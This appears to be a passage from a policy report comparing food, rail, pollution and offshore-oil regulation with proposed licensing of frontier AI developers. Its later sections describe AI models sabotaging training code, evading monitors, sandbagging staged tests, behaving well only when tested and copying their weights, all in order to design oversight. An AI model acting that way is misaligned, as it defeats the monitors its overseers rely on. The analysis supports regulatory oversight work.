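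Meat should have been one of the easier cases, because the USDA already had inspectors in every plant when it introduced HACCP. *Meat and Poultry* (2002), a report by Congress's investigative arm, the GAO, counted about 7,500 inspectors for about 5,000 plants. About 3,400 checked carcasses on slaughter lines by sight, touch and smell, and the other 4,100 oversaw the plants' HACCP systems.

In 2000 and 2001, the department also sent teams to review 47 plants in depth. They found significant HACCP violations at 44. The hazard analysis was incomplete at 42 of those, and 35 had not properly identified their critical control points.

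Coglianese and Lazer cite the first two figures as evidence of poor compliance, but the department had picked plants where it already suspected serious problems, so the figures are not a failure rate for the industry. Thirty-one of the 47 plants had failed two sets of Salmonella tests in a row, and most of the others had tested positive for Listeria or a dangerous strain of E. coli.

Even so, some plants had very bad plans despite having a permanent inspector. One plant that had failed two sets of Salmonella tests did not list Salmonella as a likely hazard. Fifteen of the 47 had left out the germ that prompted the review. Another plant recognised that incoming animals might carry a biological hazard, but listed the USDA's own inspections as its control.

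A separate series of reviews sampled plants at random, so its findings are more representative of ordinary plants. In three districts, inspectors had failed to write up basic deficiencies, such as a hazard analysis with no supporting documents, at about 91% of the plants sampled. Nationwide, inspectors recorded no HACCP violations at 55% of plants in fiscal year 2001. Department officials were surprised when GAO showed them this data. One suggested that inspectors who found nothing for a whole year might not understand their responsibilities.

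### Why a sound plan is harder to recognise

An inspector can often check whether a plant follows its plan by comparing two numbers. If the plan requires beef patties to be heated to 155°F and the logged temperature is 150°F, the plant has broken its own limit, and the inspector can see that without knowing any microbiology.

Judging whether 155°F is the right limit is much harder. The inspector would need to know nearly as much as the team that set it and be able to judge whether the plant's studies of its oven are sound. The USDA accepted that its inspectors lacked this expertise and did not expect them to assess the science. The acting chairman of the inspectors' union council said in a statement from Public Citizen, a consumer group, that they had repeatedly asked for training in judging plans. He said the agency had replied that this was "not the government's role".

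Omissions are even harder to catch, because a plant's logs don't cover hazards it never listed. GAO describes a plant that was testing a product for harmful bacteria even though its hazard analysis did not list bacteria as a likely hazard for that product. The plant therefore had no controls for the bacteria in its HACCP plan and kept no HACCP records on them.

The USDA responded by training a new group of specialists, called consumer safety officers, to review the science behind plants' HACCP plans. In one district they reviewed 59 plants, suspended three, threatened 17 with enforcement and told 24 to reassess their plans. The officers mostly started with plants that showed signs of trouble, so high numbers are to be expected, but the results suggest that people with the right training can find faults in a HACCP plan.

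The department had far too few reviewers. It had 32 in May 2002, and one official thought it might need 500. Its office in Alameda, California, had two reviewers for more than 500 plants and expected a full round of reviews to take at least four years. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a backlog like this forces plants either to keep an old plan until someone has time to look at a new one, or to change it and operate for years before anyone reviews the change. AI developers change their methods much faster than meat plants do, so a similar backlog would be worse for them.

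The FDA had even less contact with the seafood plants it regulated. Its inspectors visited each processor once a year and looked at a single product line. On about half the visits, that line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it.

Coglianese and Lazer think occasional visits can be enough to check that a firm has bought expensive equipment, because the equipment will still be there after the inspector leaves. Such visits are a poor way to check routines, which staff may follow only while someone is watching. An inspector who visited an AI developer once a year could probably confirm that it had installed hardware to protect its model files, but would find it harder to confirm that staff test models as carefully in the week before a release as they do during the visit.

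### Repeated violations and Boar's Head

Inspectors also must decide when a run of small failures means that the whole system is failing. GAO found that the USDA had no clear rule for this. At one plant, an inspector recorded two similar cases of faecal contamination five days apart and did not treat the second as a repeat. Management-based regulation itself causes part of the difficulty. Coglianese and Lazer note that because every plant has its own plan, each violation is specific to that plant, which makes it hard to enter in a standard database and compare with others.

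Enforcement was also slow. When the USDA suspended a plant, it generally put the suspension on hold, often on the same day, so the plant could keep operating while it corrected the problem. The department's guidance allowed 90 days for this. In the three districts GAO examined, suspensions stayed on hold for an average of ten months.

Two decades later, a listeria outbreak exposed a similar weakness. In July 2024, investigators traced it to liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia. The CDC eventually counted 61 illnesses and ten deaths. State inspectors working at the plant on the USDA's behalf had written 69 noncompliance records in about a year. They had reported mould, insects, dripping water and meat residue on equipment, but the plant kept operating until the outbreak.

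The USDA announced changes in December 2024. In a review published the following month, it blamed the outbreak on inadequate sanitation. Condensation had dripped onto food, and damaged floors could hold moisture. The department broadened its own listeria testing, told inspectors to check for listeria risks every week at plants that make ready-to-eat food, and promised to train them better to recognise systemic problems. It also planned closer oversight of states that inspect on its behalf.

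The inspectors at Jarratt could recognise mould and dripping water as bad signs without scientific expertise. Their records contained plenty of evidence that the firm could not keep the plant clean, but officials did not act on it firmly enough. Greater expertise would help a regulator find a hazard missing from a plan, but it would not do much to correct this failure to act unless the regulator also had a rule for when repeated failures require a full review.

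### Canada's railways and Lac-Mégantic

Canada has required railways to have safety management systems since 2001. A railway must set safety targets, identify hazards, assess and control the risks, and monitor its own performance. Transport Canada, the federal department responsible, inspects tracks and trains and also audits the management systems.

On July 5, 2013, an engineer working alone for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set seven hand brakes and left a locomotive running to keep the air brakes on. After he left, the locomotive caught fire and firefighters shut it down. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled about seven miles into the town, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Canada's Transportation Safety Board calculated that the train had needed at least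 17 hand brakes.

In its 2014 report, the board found that MMA developed a safety management system in 2002 but did not begin to implement it until 2010. The system still wasn't working effectively in 2013.

Transport Canada had reason to suspect this. Its Quebec office considered MMA a higher-risk company and inspected it more often than others. Inspectors kept finding the same kinds of problem, including trains that crews had not secured properly. MMA usually corrected a problem when inspectors pointed it out, but it would come back. The office did not audit MMA's safety management system until 2010, and it did not follow up properly to make sure the company had dealt with the causes. Like the inspectors at Jarratt, its staff recorded problems caused by bad management but did not make the company manage better.

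The Auditor General of Canada reported in November 2013 that Transport Canada had completed only about a quarter of the system audits it had planned over three years. A 2021 follow-up found that the department had improved its planning and was doing more inspections, but could not show that its oversight had made railways safer. The department checked whether railways had the required processes, but had not assessed how effective those processes were.

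Part of the difficulty is that rare disasters are hard to measure, which no auditor can change. But the department could have checked much more than whether a process existed. If a railway says it has retrained crews to secure trains, an inspector can make unannounced visits over the following months and count the hand brakes that crews have set.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

A regulator with too few experts can let private auditors do some of the checking. Coglianese and Lazer warn that the regulator must then judge both whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have noticed. They also expect an auditor to be at least slightly more lenient than a government inspector, because the firm is the auditor's client.

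Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether an auditor's relationship with the firm it audits matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, highly polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

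The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 for a new system, and the rest kept the old one. Plants in the new system could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

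Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. A standard deviation measures how much emissions vary between plants, so the average fall was modest, but it came from changing the auditor's incentives without changing the pollution limits.

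Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so they did not lack training. But because the experiment introduced random assignment, the change in pay and repeat measurements together, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports a related experiment that more than doubled the number of government inspections at randomly chosen plants in Gujarat. Compliance rose only slightly, because the regulator had already been using its own judgement to send inspectors to the plants it thought were the worst, and the extra visits went to plants with fewer violations to find. This suggests that officials who know an industry can judge where to look, which gives some support to the case for expert supervision.

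The audit results would apply best to the parts of an AI audit that someone else can repeat. If an auditor reports that a developer's security withstood an attempted break-in, another team can make its own attempt. But two auditors could honestly disagree about whether a developer has a healthy attitude to risk, and nobody could say for certain who was right.

### The staff of AI regulators

The main candidate to supervise frontier developers in the United States is the Commerce Department's CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has experience evaluating models, including 2025 tests of the performance and security of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That experience is valuable, but evaluating models is closer to testing meat for Salmonella than to reviewing a HACCP plan. Reviewing a developer's management also requires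 people who can interview staff, trace a decision through company records and recognise when a safety team has no real authority.

Money is a constraint too. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the centre's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Most civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year, while frontier developers can pay experienced researchers several times that. A new law could fund the centre from fees on developers, as New York funds its AI office, and exempt the centre's specialists from the usual pay limits.

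The centre's independence is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An expert who finds a serious flaw in a developer's plan may be unable to act on it if the White House wants the model released, or may feel pressure to find a flaw if the developer has fallen out of favour. Permanent staff and published reasons for decisions would make such interference easier to spot.

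The European Union's AI Office has clearer legal powers, including the power to appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to dangerous models. When the European Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned to staff it with about 140 people, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. But the office also promotes AI research and investment and helps to apply the rest of the AI Act, and only one of its original five units was devoted to AI safety.

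The office also has a harder job than the inspectors in American meat plants, because it has to consider whether developers' safeguards are adequate. Its lawyers can check that a framework covers every required topic, but only a small number of specialists can judge whether a particular test would reveal that a model is hiding its abilities, and many of them work for the developers.

### The auditors due by December 31

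The White House's Super Intelligence Force is relying on private auditors. Their role comes from a voluntary accord that President Trump signed on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised to set up internal controls and have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work. A committee of each company's board would then review the resulting reports.

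The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the Force on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

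These deadlines are promises by the companies and have no legal force. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". A company meets the first deadline by hiring an auditor, but Stan reports that there is no date by which the auditor must finish. The accord does say it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

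Companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for having minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to audit against. The companies also write those standards, so, as in Illinois, a company could pass its audit by setting a low standard.

The auditors' purpose is not entirely clear, either. Under the September accord, they were to assess whether a company's controls work, which is a judgement about management. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December commitment as hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing models. These tasks require different people. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand how models behave and can be attacked, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and internal controls,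 and that neither is automatically qualified to do the other's work.

Desai also objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might review controls it had helped design, or accept an assignment too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but the accord does have these gaps.

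Gujarat's old audit system had some safeguards, including government approval of auditors, but it still produced false reports. The more important problem was that industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. AI companies will hire theirs in much the same way. Illinois will forbid developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, which is sensible, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year will still have a reason to avoid upsetting the client.

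A regulator could copy the Gujarat experiment by charging developers a fee, choosing their auditors and having a second team repeat part of the work. This would suit some of the controls in the accord well, such as the companies' promise to monitor their models to keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A second team could stage a few harmless break-ins, see how many the developer's monitor catches, and compare the result with the auditor's report. Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat because few firms have the necessary skills and some may already work for the developers.

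Auditors also need to see more than policies and test results. Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. According to company emails that the newspaper saw, executives called for faster testing, and the tests then went ahead without adequate security checks. An auditor who could read internal messages and interview staff in private would have had a much better chance of finding this than one who read only OpenAI's security policy.

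### Close supervision of a few companies

The small number of frontier developers would help a regulator avoid the USDA's backlog. The Alameda office had more than 250 plants for each officer who could judge a plan. An AI regulator with 50 specialists and five developers to oversee could assign ten specialists to each. They could read every plan in full, question the people who wrote it and return a month later to see what had changed.

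They could also compare the plans. If four developers analyse the risk that a model will sabotage safety research and the fifth does not, the omission is easy to notice. This would be useful because incomplete hazard analysis was the most common failing in the in-depth meat reviews. Comparison would not reveal a hazard that all five had missed, and more specialists would not help much with AI risks that nobody yet understands.

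But specialists who spend years with the same few companies may come to share the companies' point of view. They depend on company staff for information and may hope to work for the companies later. Experts in this field already change jobs often, as several contributors to the Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues have done.

In 2009, David Beim of Columbia University led a review of how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised large banks before the financial crisis. The New York Fed had examiners who specialised in particular institutions and knew them well. But Beim's team found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that staff were often afraid to speak up, problems that more expertise would not necessarily have solved.

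Having few licensees also makes suspension, the heaviest penalty, harder to use. If the USDA closes one meat plant, thousands of others can supply its customers. Suspending one of five frontier developers could disrupt many businesses and reduce the company's value by billions of dollars, and the developer would know how reluctant officials were to do it. The USDA often put suspensions on hold even for individual plants. An AI regulator would need smaller penalties that it was willing to use, such as pausing one project or limiting access to one model.

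The FDA's annual visits to fish processors and Transport Canada's infrequent audits gave both agencies too little information, so keeping inspectors at a distance would not solve the problem. It would be better to combine permanent supervisors with occasional outsiders. The USDA's visiting teams found problems that inspectors in the plants had missed or stopped noticing, and the repeat measurements in Gujarat exposed false reports. If government evaluators worked inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, the regulator could rotate them every few years and send a separate team to redo part of their work.

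The regulator would still have to draw that team from a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked, or may later work, at the companies under review. It could borrow people from the UK AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office, who have less to gain from pleasing an American developer. But they would need access to company secrets, which the US government might not want foreign officials to see.

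## What approval in advance adds, and what an AI developer's licence would contain

A regulator can judge a company's plan before the company acts on it, keep the plan on file without judging it, or read it later, during an inspection or after an accident. Coglianese and Lazer describe these as alternatives under any management-based rule. In each case, the company still has to analyse its hazards, pick its controls and follow its plan. Prior approval means the company cannot start until it has persuaded an official that the plan is good enough, whereas without it a company with a bad plan can carry on until an official finds the fault and proves it.

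### When early approval is worth the trouble

Coglianese and Lazer say four things should affect the choice: how clearly the law can define a good plan, how much of the planning the regulator needs to see, how much help firms need, and how many staff the regulator has.

If nobody can write down in advance what makes a plan acceptable, it is better for the official and the firm to work that out before the firm builds anything. This applies strongly to frontier AI, where even the developers disagree about how much margin to leave between a test result and a danger threshold. Approval in advance also lets the official see the planning, and a firm is less likely to treat planning as a formality if an official is asking questions while it plans. Approval helps less with hidden hazards, because the official still depends on what the firm submits.

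Early involvement also lets a regulator that has seen many plans share what it has learned, though an AI regulator would have little to share at first. In most industries, the need for extra staff is a reason not to require approval, because an agency that approves plans still has to inspect afterwards. With only about five frontier developers, though, an AI regulator could probably have enough staff to do both.

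Coglianese and Lazer illustrate the point about staffing with fish processing. Canada could afford to approve processors' HACCP plans in advance, while the FDA apparently could not. A Canadian-style review should at least have caught the many American plans that broke the rule by leaving parts out. But the comparison is about the cost of approval and doesn't show whether Canadian fish was any safer. The North Sea is the best place to look for evidence on whether advance approval improves safety.

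### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On July 6, 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform off Scotland, took a pump out of service and removed its safety valve for maintenance. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Fuel leaked and exploded, the fire burst the gas pipelines connected to the platform, and 167 men died.

Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Parliament's new regulations followed in 1992, and the current version is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. A safety case must contain enough detail to demonstrate that:

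- the operator's management system is adequate to keep the operator within the law and to control its contractors;
- the operator has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- the operator has assessed how likely and how serious each of those accidents would be, and has taken or will take suitable measures against them.

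The British rules are more demanding than California's SB 53, which only requires a developer to describe its approach. A British operator has to show that its approach is adequate and send in design details early enough to act on the regulator's comments. An independent verifier also examines the equipment that matters most for safety.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates offshore safety jointly with a government department, sets out the review process in its *Framework Diagram* (2021). Within the first 15 days, officials return any case with little prospect of acceptance. Specialists then assess the case, each in their own subject, and send the operator a list of problems to resolve. A separate official decides whether to accept the case, by day 180 for a production platform and by day 90 for a mobile drilling rig or a major change.

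Acceptance means that the regulator finds the operator's demonstration convincing. It does not certify that the platform is safe, and the operator remains responsible for running it as the case describes.

Acceptance is also not permanent. Under the 2015 regulations, the operator must thoroughly review the case at least every five years. It must submit any revision that makes a "material change" to the regulator three months in advance, and the regulator must accept that revision separately. The regulator can also order revisions, but it must give reasons and allow at least 28 days. If it does not accept the revisions, it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating.

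### What the offshore record shows

HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the end of November 1995 and refused none, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. But HSE accepted many of them only after operators committed to major improvement programmes. These commitments are the most direct evidence of what approval added. Operators that wanted to keep producing oil had a strong reason to agree to the work, and HSE did not have to take anyone to court to get it.

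An official evaluation in 1995 estimated that the regime had cut the average worker's risk by about 70%. The estimate was based on a sample of the operating companies' own calculations of how much safer their platforms should be, not on accident counts, and the companies had an interest in the result.

Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure because they happen often enough to count, and a large one can lead to a disaster like Piper Alpha. The table combines figures from HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2* (2003) with unvalidated figures from its *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026).

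| Severity of leak | 1997/98 | 1999/2000 | 2001/02 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 13 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Significant | 139 | 127 | 109 | 19 |
| Minor | 66 | 95 | 128 | 48 |

Serious leaks fell a great deal, but every installation needed an accepted safety case throughout these years, so the table doesn't show how much approval contributed. Between 1999/2000 and 2001/02, HSE and the industry were running a joint campaign to halve major and significant leaks by 2004, which may well explain more of the fall in those two years than approvals from the mid-1990s. By early 2003 HSE was also sending inspectors to the worst performers and publishing an anonymous ranking of operators, which may have contributed to later falls. The North Sea also produces much less oil and gas than it did then, which leaves fewer places for a leak to happen. Minor leaks rose at first, probably because operators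 were reporting more of them.

Acheampong and colleagues tried to account for some of these influences with a regression covering 1995 to 2011. Energy Voice reports that they found leaks fell by an average of 3.2% a year after controlling for factors such as the age and type of installation. That compounds to a fall of about 40% over 16 years. The article attributes the fall to the safety case regime, but the data begin in the year HSE finished accepting the first round of cases. Because the study has so little data from before the regime and no British platforms outside it for comparison, it is better evidence that leaks declined under the regime than that the regime caused the decline.

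The figures on injuries are similarly mixed. OEUK (2024), the industry's trade body, called 2022 the safest year on record to work offshore and counted no work-related deaths since 2016, but also called the number of leaks "unacceptably high". Two of the leaks in 2022 were major. Injury rates rose in 2024, according to OEUK. In February 2026, Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha, had another major leak, of hydraulic oil.

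An accepted safety case also does not ensure that workers follow it. In *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), HSE warned that it was still finding serious failings in how operators isolate equipment from oil and gas before people work on it. Poor isolation started the Piper Alpha disaster 37 years earlier.

A government review of the 2005 regulations concluded that safety cases were still considered the most effective way to regulate offshore installations. But HSE describes the review as "light touch", and it drew largely on surveys and workshops with companies, safety representatives and regulators. These groups know how the current system works, but they are poor judges of whether another would work better.

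### Cost, delay and false assurance

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* estimates that complying with the offshore rules cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion up to the end of 1995. That is roughly £5 million to £6 million for each of the 225 accepted cases. A frontier AI developer could easily pay this, though a small oil company might struggle to.

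A three-month wait for approval would hurt an AI developer more than a platform operator, because the operator expects to run its platform for decades, while the developer might release several models in those three months. Requiring approval can also keep an old plan in place if an operator decides a safer method is not worth another application. HSE's assessors do not have to reassess information that the regulator has already accepted. This saves a lot of time, but they could easily miss a mistake that got through the first review.

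The most serious criticism is that a safety case can make a dangerous operation look safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, said it had missed obvious risks. He said safety cases had become glossy documents by consultants that gave people a false sense of security, which he called "paper safety".

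Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who advised the presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon, thinks the method is at fault. Leveson (2014) argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is and overlook the rest. She says most of the published safety cases she has seen were wrong. Wilkinson replied in a review of her work that the North Sea data do not support her doubts, and that she gives too much weight to Nimrod. He has a point about Nimrod, since the Ministry of Defence commissioned the safety case for its own aircraft and no independent regulator had to accept it. His appeal to the North Sea is less persuasive, because so many other things were improving there.

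Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find little empirical evidence on the benefits of safety cases in any industry, so there is little data against Leveson's argument. That argument would apply especially strongly to AI developers, because the people who write a developer's safety case will usually want to release the model and will know much less about how it works than an engineer knows about an oil platform.

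The argument in an AI safety case would also have to change as models improved. For a weak model, the developer can argue that it could not do serious harm even if it tried. That argument fails once a model can break into well-defended computers. The developer then has to show that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would not attempt anything harmful. Evidence that a model would not attempt harm is the hardest to trust, because the model may behave well only when it detects a test.

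A regulator could reduce the bias by having a separate team write the strongest case against the developer's plan before the regulator decides whether to approve it. The team would look for hazards the plan omits and for tests the model could have passed by luck or deceit, and the developer would have to answer its objections in writing. This would cost more than reading the developer's document, but the regulator would then be checking more than whether the document is internally consistent.

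### Turning a HACCP plan into a licence

The following example shows one way to design a licence that uses approval where it seems most useful. All the numbers in it are invented.

| HACCP element | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | List how each model could cause serious harm, alone or combined with other models and tools |
| Critical control points | The start of training, internal use, release, and storage of the model's weights |
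| Critical limits | A test result or security condition that must hold at each of those points |
| Monitoring | Continuous checks on what the model does and who can reach it |
| Corrective actions | A response, written in advance, for each limit that the developer might breach |
| Verification | Internal audit, outside tests and attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Records | Logs and decisions that an inspector can check and the model cannot alter |

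A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model, so their storage needs a control point even though storing them doesn't look like a step in production.

Smith warns that a licence covering only release would miss dangers that arise earlier. If a data centre has weak security, for example, another country could steal a model before its developer has decided whether to release it. He recommends testing models at intervals during training, again before release, and continuously afterwards. Each control point therefore needs its own limit:

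| Control point | Main question | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Are the safeguards strong enough for the model this run might produce? | An outside team has failed to break into the data centre within the past six months |
| Internal use | Could the model do harm through the company's own systems? | A monitor catches at least 95% of staged attempts at sabotage |
| Release | Could customers or thieves misuse the model? | Expert attackers need at least 40 hours to get round the safeguards |
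| Storage of weights | Could anyone copy the model? | No employee can move the weights alone, and the network blocks any transfer that large |

These limits rest on much weaker science than the 155°F cooking temperature for a beef patty. Nobody knows how many hours of expert attack correspond to an acceptable chance of disaster. They do, however, set a definite point at which the developer has to stop, and the developer has chosen and defended that point before knowing whether stopping there would be inconvenient.

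### One model, from first plan to fresh approval

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants its researchers to use it as an assistant that writes and runs code. No customer will have access. The developer would not need anyone's permission under a rule that applied only at release.

The risk analysis begins with a map of every system the model could reach, much as a meat plant's begins with a flow diagram. The team then asks what could go wrong at each one. The model might hide a flaw in the code that trains its successor, weaken a safety test, copy its own weights, or break out through the internet, as OpenAI's models did before getting into Hugging Face. Staff might also misuse the model. The team decides that sabotage of training code is serious and plausible enough to need a limit.

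As a safeguard, a second AI system will read everything the model does and alert a person to anything suspicious. The limit is that this monitor must catch at least 95% of attempts at sabotage. To test it, staff stage 59 realistic attempts, and the monitor has to catch all of them. If its true catch rate were only 95%, the chance of a perfect score would be:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

A perfect score therefore gives the developer about 95% confidence that the monitor meets the limit, at least for the kinds of sabotage that staff thought to stage. A monitor that only just met the limit would still miss one attempt in twenty, so the plan also requires a person to approve any change the model makes to training code or safety tests.

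The regulator reviews the analysis, the limit and the test results, and its own team stages attempts that the developer has not seen. The regulator then accepts the plan, and the researchers start work.

Monitoring continues every day, and staff run a new set of staged attempts every week. In the seventh week the monitor misses three. As the plan requires, the model automatically loses its ability to change code, and staff recheck everything it has written since the last perfect score, as a meat plant holds the patties it has cooked since the last good temperature reading. They find that the monitor misses sabotage when the model spreads it over several harmless-looking edits. The developer reports the breach to the regulator within three days, retrains the monitor and restores the model's access only after another perfect score.

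The records show who gave the model access, what it did, which alerts the monitor raised and how quickly someone responded. They are stored on a system the model can't write to. An inspector can pick a week at random and follow one alert to its conclusion, which is a better check than asking whether the company has a procedure for alerts.

A few months later, the human reviewers cannot keep up with the model, and the company wants to let it change training code without their approval. The company needs new approval from the regulator for this, because it removes a safeguard the accepted plan relied on. It would also need approval to give the model wider access to the internet or to replace it with a much more capable one. If the company switched to a faster monitor that passed the same tests, it would only need to record the change.

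The staged sabotage is the weak point. The developer will probably need the model's help to invent realistic attempts, and a model that held back its best ideas would make the monitor look better than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent models more often evade a monitor that sees only their actions. This is a reason to let the monitor see as much else as possible, and to keep some safeguards that do not depend on catching the model, such as denying it access to the weights.

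### Audits, reports and sanctions

The licence would also have to ensure that the company kept working this way after the regulator's team left. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that developers should set up a team that examines whether their risk management works and reports directly to the board. The idea comes from the "three lines" model of corporate governance, which is common in finance. At an AI company, the first line would be the teams that build and run models. The second would be the risk and safety staff who help those teams and challenge their decisions. The third would be internal auditors, who would not answer to senior management.

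In the example, the safety staff would run the weekly tests, and the internal auditors would check whether anyone had made the tests easier to pass. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Employees could then raise concerns with someone other than the managers responsible for a release. He acknowledges that an internal audit team creates friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practice. A board that wants the model released may also ignore the team. The licence could therefore require the team to send its reports to the regulator and the board at the same time.

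The developer would have to report every breach of a limit and every escape from a test environment, even if it did no damage. Inspectors would need the right to arrive unannounced, read internal messages, interview staff in private and test any model, including one the company had not finished training. The regulator could also attach conditions to a particular company's licence. For instance, a developer with a history of late security repairs might have to complete any overdue repairs before its next training run.

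The offshore rules offer a sensible sequence for suspension. The regulator would order a revision, give its reasons and set a deadline, then suspend the plan if the new version was still inadequate. In an emergency it could stop the activity at once. Often it would need to suspend only a single control point, for example by stopping internal use of one model or forbidding new training runs, while existing customers kept their service. Storage is an exception. A company that loses its licence still has the weights, so its duty to protect them would have to outlast the licence.

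The law should also set some minimum standards, so that a developer could not get a licence for a thorough plan with weak limits. Deciding how detailed to make these standards is a familiar problem. Massachusetts asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, while EPA lists eight topics that a chemical plant's operating procedures must cover, from start-up to equipment inspections. Coglianese and Lazer point out that an inspector can more easily bend vague requirements in a firm's favour, while very specific ones remove the flexibility that justified management-based regulation. Regulators often write general rules and add detailed guidance that firms do not have to follow, though firms may come to treat it as binding.

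For AI, the binding minimum could cover security for the weights, a list of hazards that every analysis must address, and independent testing of every limit. It should also require a developer that has breached a limit to get new approval before relaxing it. SB 53 lets developers relax a breached limit without approval, and closing that gap may be approval's most useful addition to the existing state laws.

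### Keeping up with AI that does research

Smith suggested in 2024 that speed might be the most important quality of an AI regulator, and the case for speed has since become much stronger. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If an AI regulator had followed HSE's timetable for a new platform, a developer that applied in February to let a model lead 1% of its research would not have received an answer until August.

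Suppose five developers each make 200 safety-related changes a year, and the regulator has to approve every one. If reviewing each change takes a specialist ten days, the regulator needs 10,000 specialist days a year. Fifty specialists working 220 days each can supply 11,000, so they would have almost no time left for inspections. If developers waited 90 days for each decision, each would have about 50 changes pending at any time, and officials would be judging each change against a system that the others were about to alter.

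Alternatively, the regulator could approve the developer's procedure for managing change. The procedure would set out how the developer decides whether a change is major, who reviews it and what evidence they need. This resembles the management-of-change step in PSM, except that the regulator would have to accept the procedure first and would still decide on major changes itself. If 10 of each developer's 200 changes were major and took 40 days each to review, the regulator would need 2,000 specialist-days. Checking a tenth of the minor changes, at five days each, would take another 475. The total is less than a quarter of the specialist-days its staff can supply.

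Offshore regulation already has a step between full approval and none. Under the 2015 regulations, an operator that wants to drill a new well must notify the regulator at least 21 days beforehand and may not start if the regulator objects, but it does not have to revise the platform's safety case. Drilling a well is similar in several ways to a large training run. Each one is dangerous and carries its own risks, but the method is broadly familiar. An AI licence could require the same kind of notice for training runs that stay within the accepted plan, perhaps with a shorter wait.

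When a regulator approves a procedure, the developer decides which changes are major, and has an incentive to call them minor because major changes mean delay. Offshore operators make a similar decision, and their industry has published its own *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*. An AI regulator would do better to define the main triggers itself, and to penalise a developer for calling a major change minor even if no harm resulted.

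Even a developer that classified each change honestly could miss a large change made in small steps. A model that leads 26% of a company's research probably got there through hundreds of decisions to trust it with slightly more, each of which could have looked minor. The procedure therefore needs a limit on total change since the last approval. Suppose a developer needed fresh approval whenever the share of research led by AI had risen by ten percentage points. If the share had risen steadily, Anthropic would have reached that limit about 72 days after February's figure. If it had then kept the share constant during a 90-day review, the share would have been about 14% in August instead of 26%.

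Whether that delay would be helpful or harmful depends on how dangerous the extra automation was. If the safeguards were keeping up, the company would have lost months of useful research for nothing. If they were not, the delay would have given people time to notice. A regulator that could decide in two weeks would hold up much less research, but it would have little time to find a flaw that the developer had missed.

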